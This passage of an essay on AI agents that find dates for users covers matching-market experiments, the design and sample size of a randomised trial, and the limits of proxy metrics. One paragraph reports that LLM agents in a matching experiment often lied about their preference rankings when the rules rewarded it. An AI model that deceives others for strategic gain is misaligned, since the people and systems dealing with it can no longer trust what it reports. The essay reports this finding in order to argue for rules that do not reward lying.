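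An agent with this habit would accept the first invitation that suited its user's calendar, and the men with the fastest agents would get the dates. But this is probably a limit of skill, because newer models may learn to compare offers before accepting one. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the design of their market and the weaknesses of the models combined to produce the poor choices. The experiment is less informative about crowding, because a restaurant can serve many customers in an evening, whereas Dina can go on a date with only one man.

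The second experiment did include that kind of scarcity. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had five agents on one side of a market seek partners among five on the other. The agents played job seekers and companies, students and schools, or parents and nurseries, and each had a ranking of the agents on the other side. The researchers called a result stable if no two agents preferred each other to the partners they got. In dating, a result would be unstable if two people would both rather leave their partners for each other.

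In some trials the agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds. In others they submitted rankings and a central procedure paired them. In one such procedure, deferred acceptance, Adam and Ben might both ask Dina, their first choice, while Carl asks Eve. Dina prefers Ben, so she provisionally accepts him and turns Adam down. Adam then asks Eve, who prefers him to Carl and switches. Carl asks Fay, his next choice, and she accepts. No acceptance is final until the asking stops, so no one loses a better partner by accepting too early.

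| How the agents found partners | Share of trials with a stable result |
|---|---|
| Free negotiation, random conversation partners each round | At most 60% in any setting |
| Free negotiation, one side chooses whom to address | Mostly below 70%, but 99–100% in three settings |
| Deferred acceptance | At least 86% in every setting |

Agents were also more honest than people under deferred acceptance, a central matching procedure where proposers can't gain by lying about their rankings. 95% of agents gave their true ranking, compared with about 55% of people in a similar experiment. When the procedure instead made every early acceptance final, many agents lied about their rankings, and often got a better partner by doing so. An app that matched people through agents would therefore need rules that don't reward lying, because agents may exploit bad rules more thoroughly than people would.

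A central procedure would also end the race to send more messages, since each person submits only one ranking. But it would not give agents the information they lack. Hoshino and colleagues told every agent its own exact preferences and everyone else's, whereas Adam, before meeting Dina and Eve, doesn't know which of them he prefers. The app's designers would also have to decide which side asks, because deferred acceptance gives people on that side the best partners they could have in any stable matching and gives people on the other side the worst.

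The software that agents use to deal with one another has no such procedure built in. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), existing standards cover how an agent reaches a service, pays for it and proves its identity, but not how to decide who gets something that many agents request.

### How agents could help both sides

Competition cancels only the gains that one user makes at another's expense. If agents save both people a wasted evening, everyone can be better off. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) gives the example of a customer's agent asking a caterer whether the menu can accommodate a guest's dietary restriction that the listing doesn't mention. This saves a phone call and can reveal a problem that the customer would otherwise discover only when the food arrived.

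In dating, Adam's agent could ask Fay's whether she plans to move abroad next year. Suppose that a quarter of first dates are hopeless because of a fact like this, and that agents could screen them all out beforehand. The chance that a first date leads to a lasting relationship would rise from 4% to 5.3%, and a user's chance of finding one over 26 dates would rise from 65% to about 76%. Nobody else would lose a reply or a date, and the women would benefit as much as the men.

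An agent's advantage over a form is that it can ask unusual questions that matter to only a few users. This works only if the other user has told her agent the answer and is willing to share it. As agents become common, this kind of help may keep its value better than faster messaging, because an agent that checks facts is more useful when more people have agents that can answer.

### A trial with four groups

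A randomised trial could show whether agents help people find partners. Researchers would recruit single people who want a lasting relationship and assign each of them at random to one of four groups for six months:

| Group | What its members get |
|---|---|
| No help | A dating app with a shared pool of people |
| Human matchmaker | The same app and pool, plus a matchmaker's suggestions and advice |
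| AI adviser | The same app and pool, plus advice from a model; members write their own messages |
| AI delegate | The same app and pool, plus an agent that chooses people, writes to them and arranges dates |

Without random assignment, the groups would differ from the start. In the Fledge.Love survey, the people most enthusiastic about agents tended to be those whose matches rarely turned into conversations, so comparing people who volunteer to use agents with those who don't could make agents look worse than they are.

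Everyone in the pool would have agreed beforehand to hear from agents, and each agent would identify itself in its first message. The app's owner would have to take part, so no agent would break the app's terms. This design would remove the limits of consent and access from the trial. To show how much those limits matter elsewhere, the researchers should also report how many people they invited to the pool and how many refused. If only one in ten agreed, even an excellent result would apply to a small part of the market.

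The researchers would publish the main outcome, and when they would measure it, before anyone enrolled. A suitable outcome is whether, twelve months after assignment, the participant is still in a relationship that began during the six months of help, and so has lasted at least six months. The partner would confirm this separately. Relationships that began offline would count too, since an agent may take up evenings that its user would otherwise have spent meeting people offline. The researchers would analyze all participants in their assigned groups, even those who stopped using the service after a week.

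Fixing all this in advance keeps researchers from mistaking chance for an effect. If they measure ten unrelated outcomes and the agent affects none of them, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test. They could still record other outcomes, such as both partners' satisfaction after two years and how recipients felt about the agents, as long as they didn't make one of these the main result afterwards.

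Experiments on working dating sites are feasible. *Happy Birthday?* (2026), a paper on age labels in dating, cites two field experiments, a randomised one by Bapna and colleagues (2016) and another by Chen, Hsieh and Lin.

By the time such a trial ended, its model would be out of date. The researchers could make use of this by giving half of the delegate group an older model and the other half the newest one. If the newer model got more replies and dates but no more relationships, there would be much less reason to wait for the next model.

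### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that 20% of the people without help find a relationship that meets the standard. At a 4% chance per first date, this is what we would expect after five or six dates. Suppose also that an agent raises the share to 30%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the number of people needed in each group is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The factor of 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For rates of 20% and 30%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 people per group and 1,160 in all.

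| Share with an agent, compared with 20% without help | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 25% | About 1,090 |
| 30% | About 290 |
| 35% | About 135 |
| 40% | About 80 |

A company with tens of thousands of users could easily recruit 1,160, but the study would need more. If a fifth of participants can't be reached after a year, the researchers need to start with about 360 per group. People in the no-help group can also use a chatbot on their own. If a quarter of them did and benefited as much as the agent's users, the difference would shrink to 7.5 points and the study would need about 540 people per group, before allowing for dropouts.

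The human matchmakers would be the most expensive part. Blaine Anderson charges at least $35,000 per client, so 290 clients would cost more than $10 million. The researchers could instead hire matchmakers on a salary, or make that group smaller and accept a less precise comparison. Leaving the group out would be a loss, since the Reddit user could hire a matchmaker instead of using an AI agent.

### Testing a whole town

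Even a large trial of individuals can miss the effect of competition. In the example with 100 men, a researcher who gave agents to half of them would find that those men got 2.7 replies a week and the others 1.3. The researcher would correctly report that men with agents got about twice as many replies. But the total number of replies would not have changed, because the extra replies would otherwise have gone to the men without agents.

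To detect this, researchers would have to vary how common agents are. They could offer agents to 10% of single people in some towns and 80% in others, then count new lasting relationships among all single people in each town, including those without agents. If competition cancels the gains, agent users will do better than their neighbours in both kinds of town, but the towns with many agents won't have more new couples overall. If agents mostly save people from hopeless dates, the towns with many agents should have more new couples.

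Such a trial would need many towns, because one university town and one retirement town differ for reasons unrelated to agents. A dating service that operates separately on different campuses, as Ditto does, could more easily run a version of this trial by randomly choosing which campuses get the agent first.

### More dates without more couples

Companies will be tempted to measure success by matches or first dates, which they can count sooner than lasting relationships. But matches and dates can increase without leading to more relationships. Suppose that 100 users without an agent go on 500 first dates in six months, and 4% of the dates lead to a lasting relationship, for a total of 20. An agent then doubles the number of dates by inviting people the users would have passed over, and the rate falls to 2%. The company can advertise twice as many dates, but its users have gone on 500 more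 dates and still have 20 relationships.

A proxy such as the number of first dates can also fall when an agent works well, because people who find a partner stop dating. Suppose a user goes on one first date a week for up to 26 weeks and stops if he finds a partner. If each date has a 4% chance of leading to a partner, he goes on about 16 dates on average. If an agent's choices doubled that chance to 8%, the average would drop to about 11. A company that judged the agent by first dates would see a fall of almost a third and might switch it off.

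Second dates are a closer proxy, but they need checking as well. Researchers would have to show, over several randomised trials, that agents which produced more second dates also produced more lasting relationships. Finding that users with more second dates are more likely to end up in a relationship isn't enough, because that would be true in every group even if all the extra second dates the agent arranged led nowhere. Once the trials had shown the link, a company could test a new model in weeks instead of a year.
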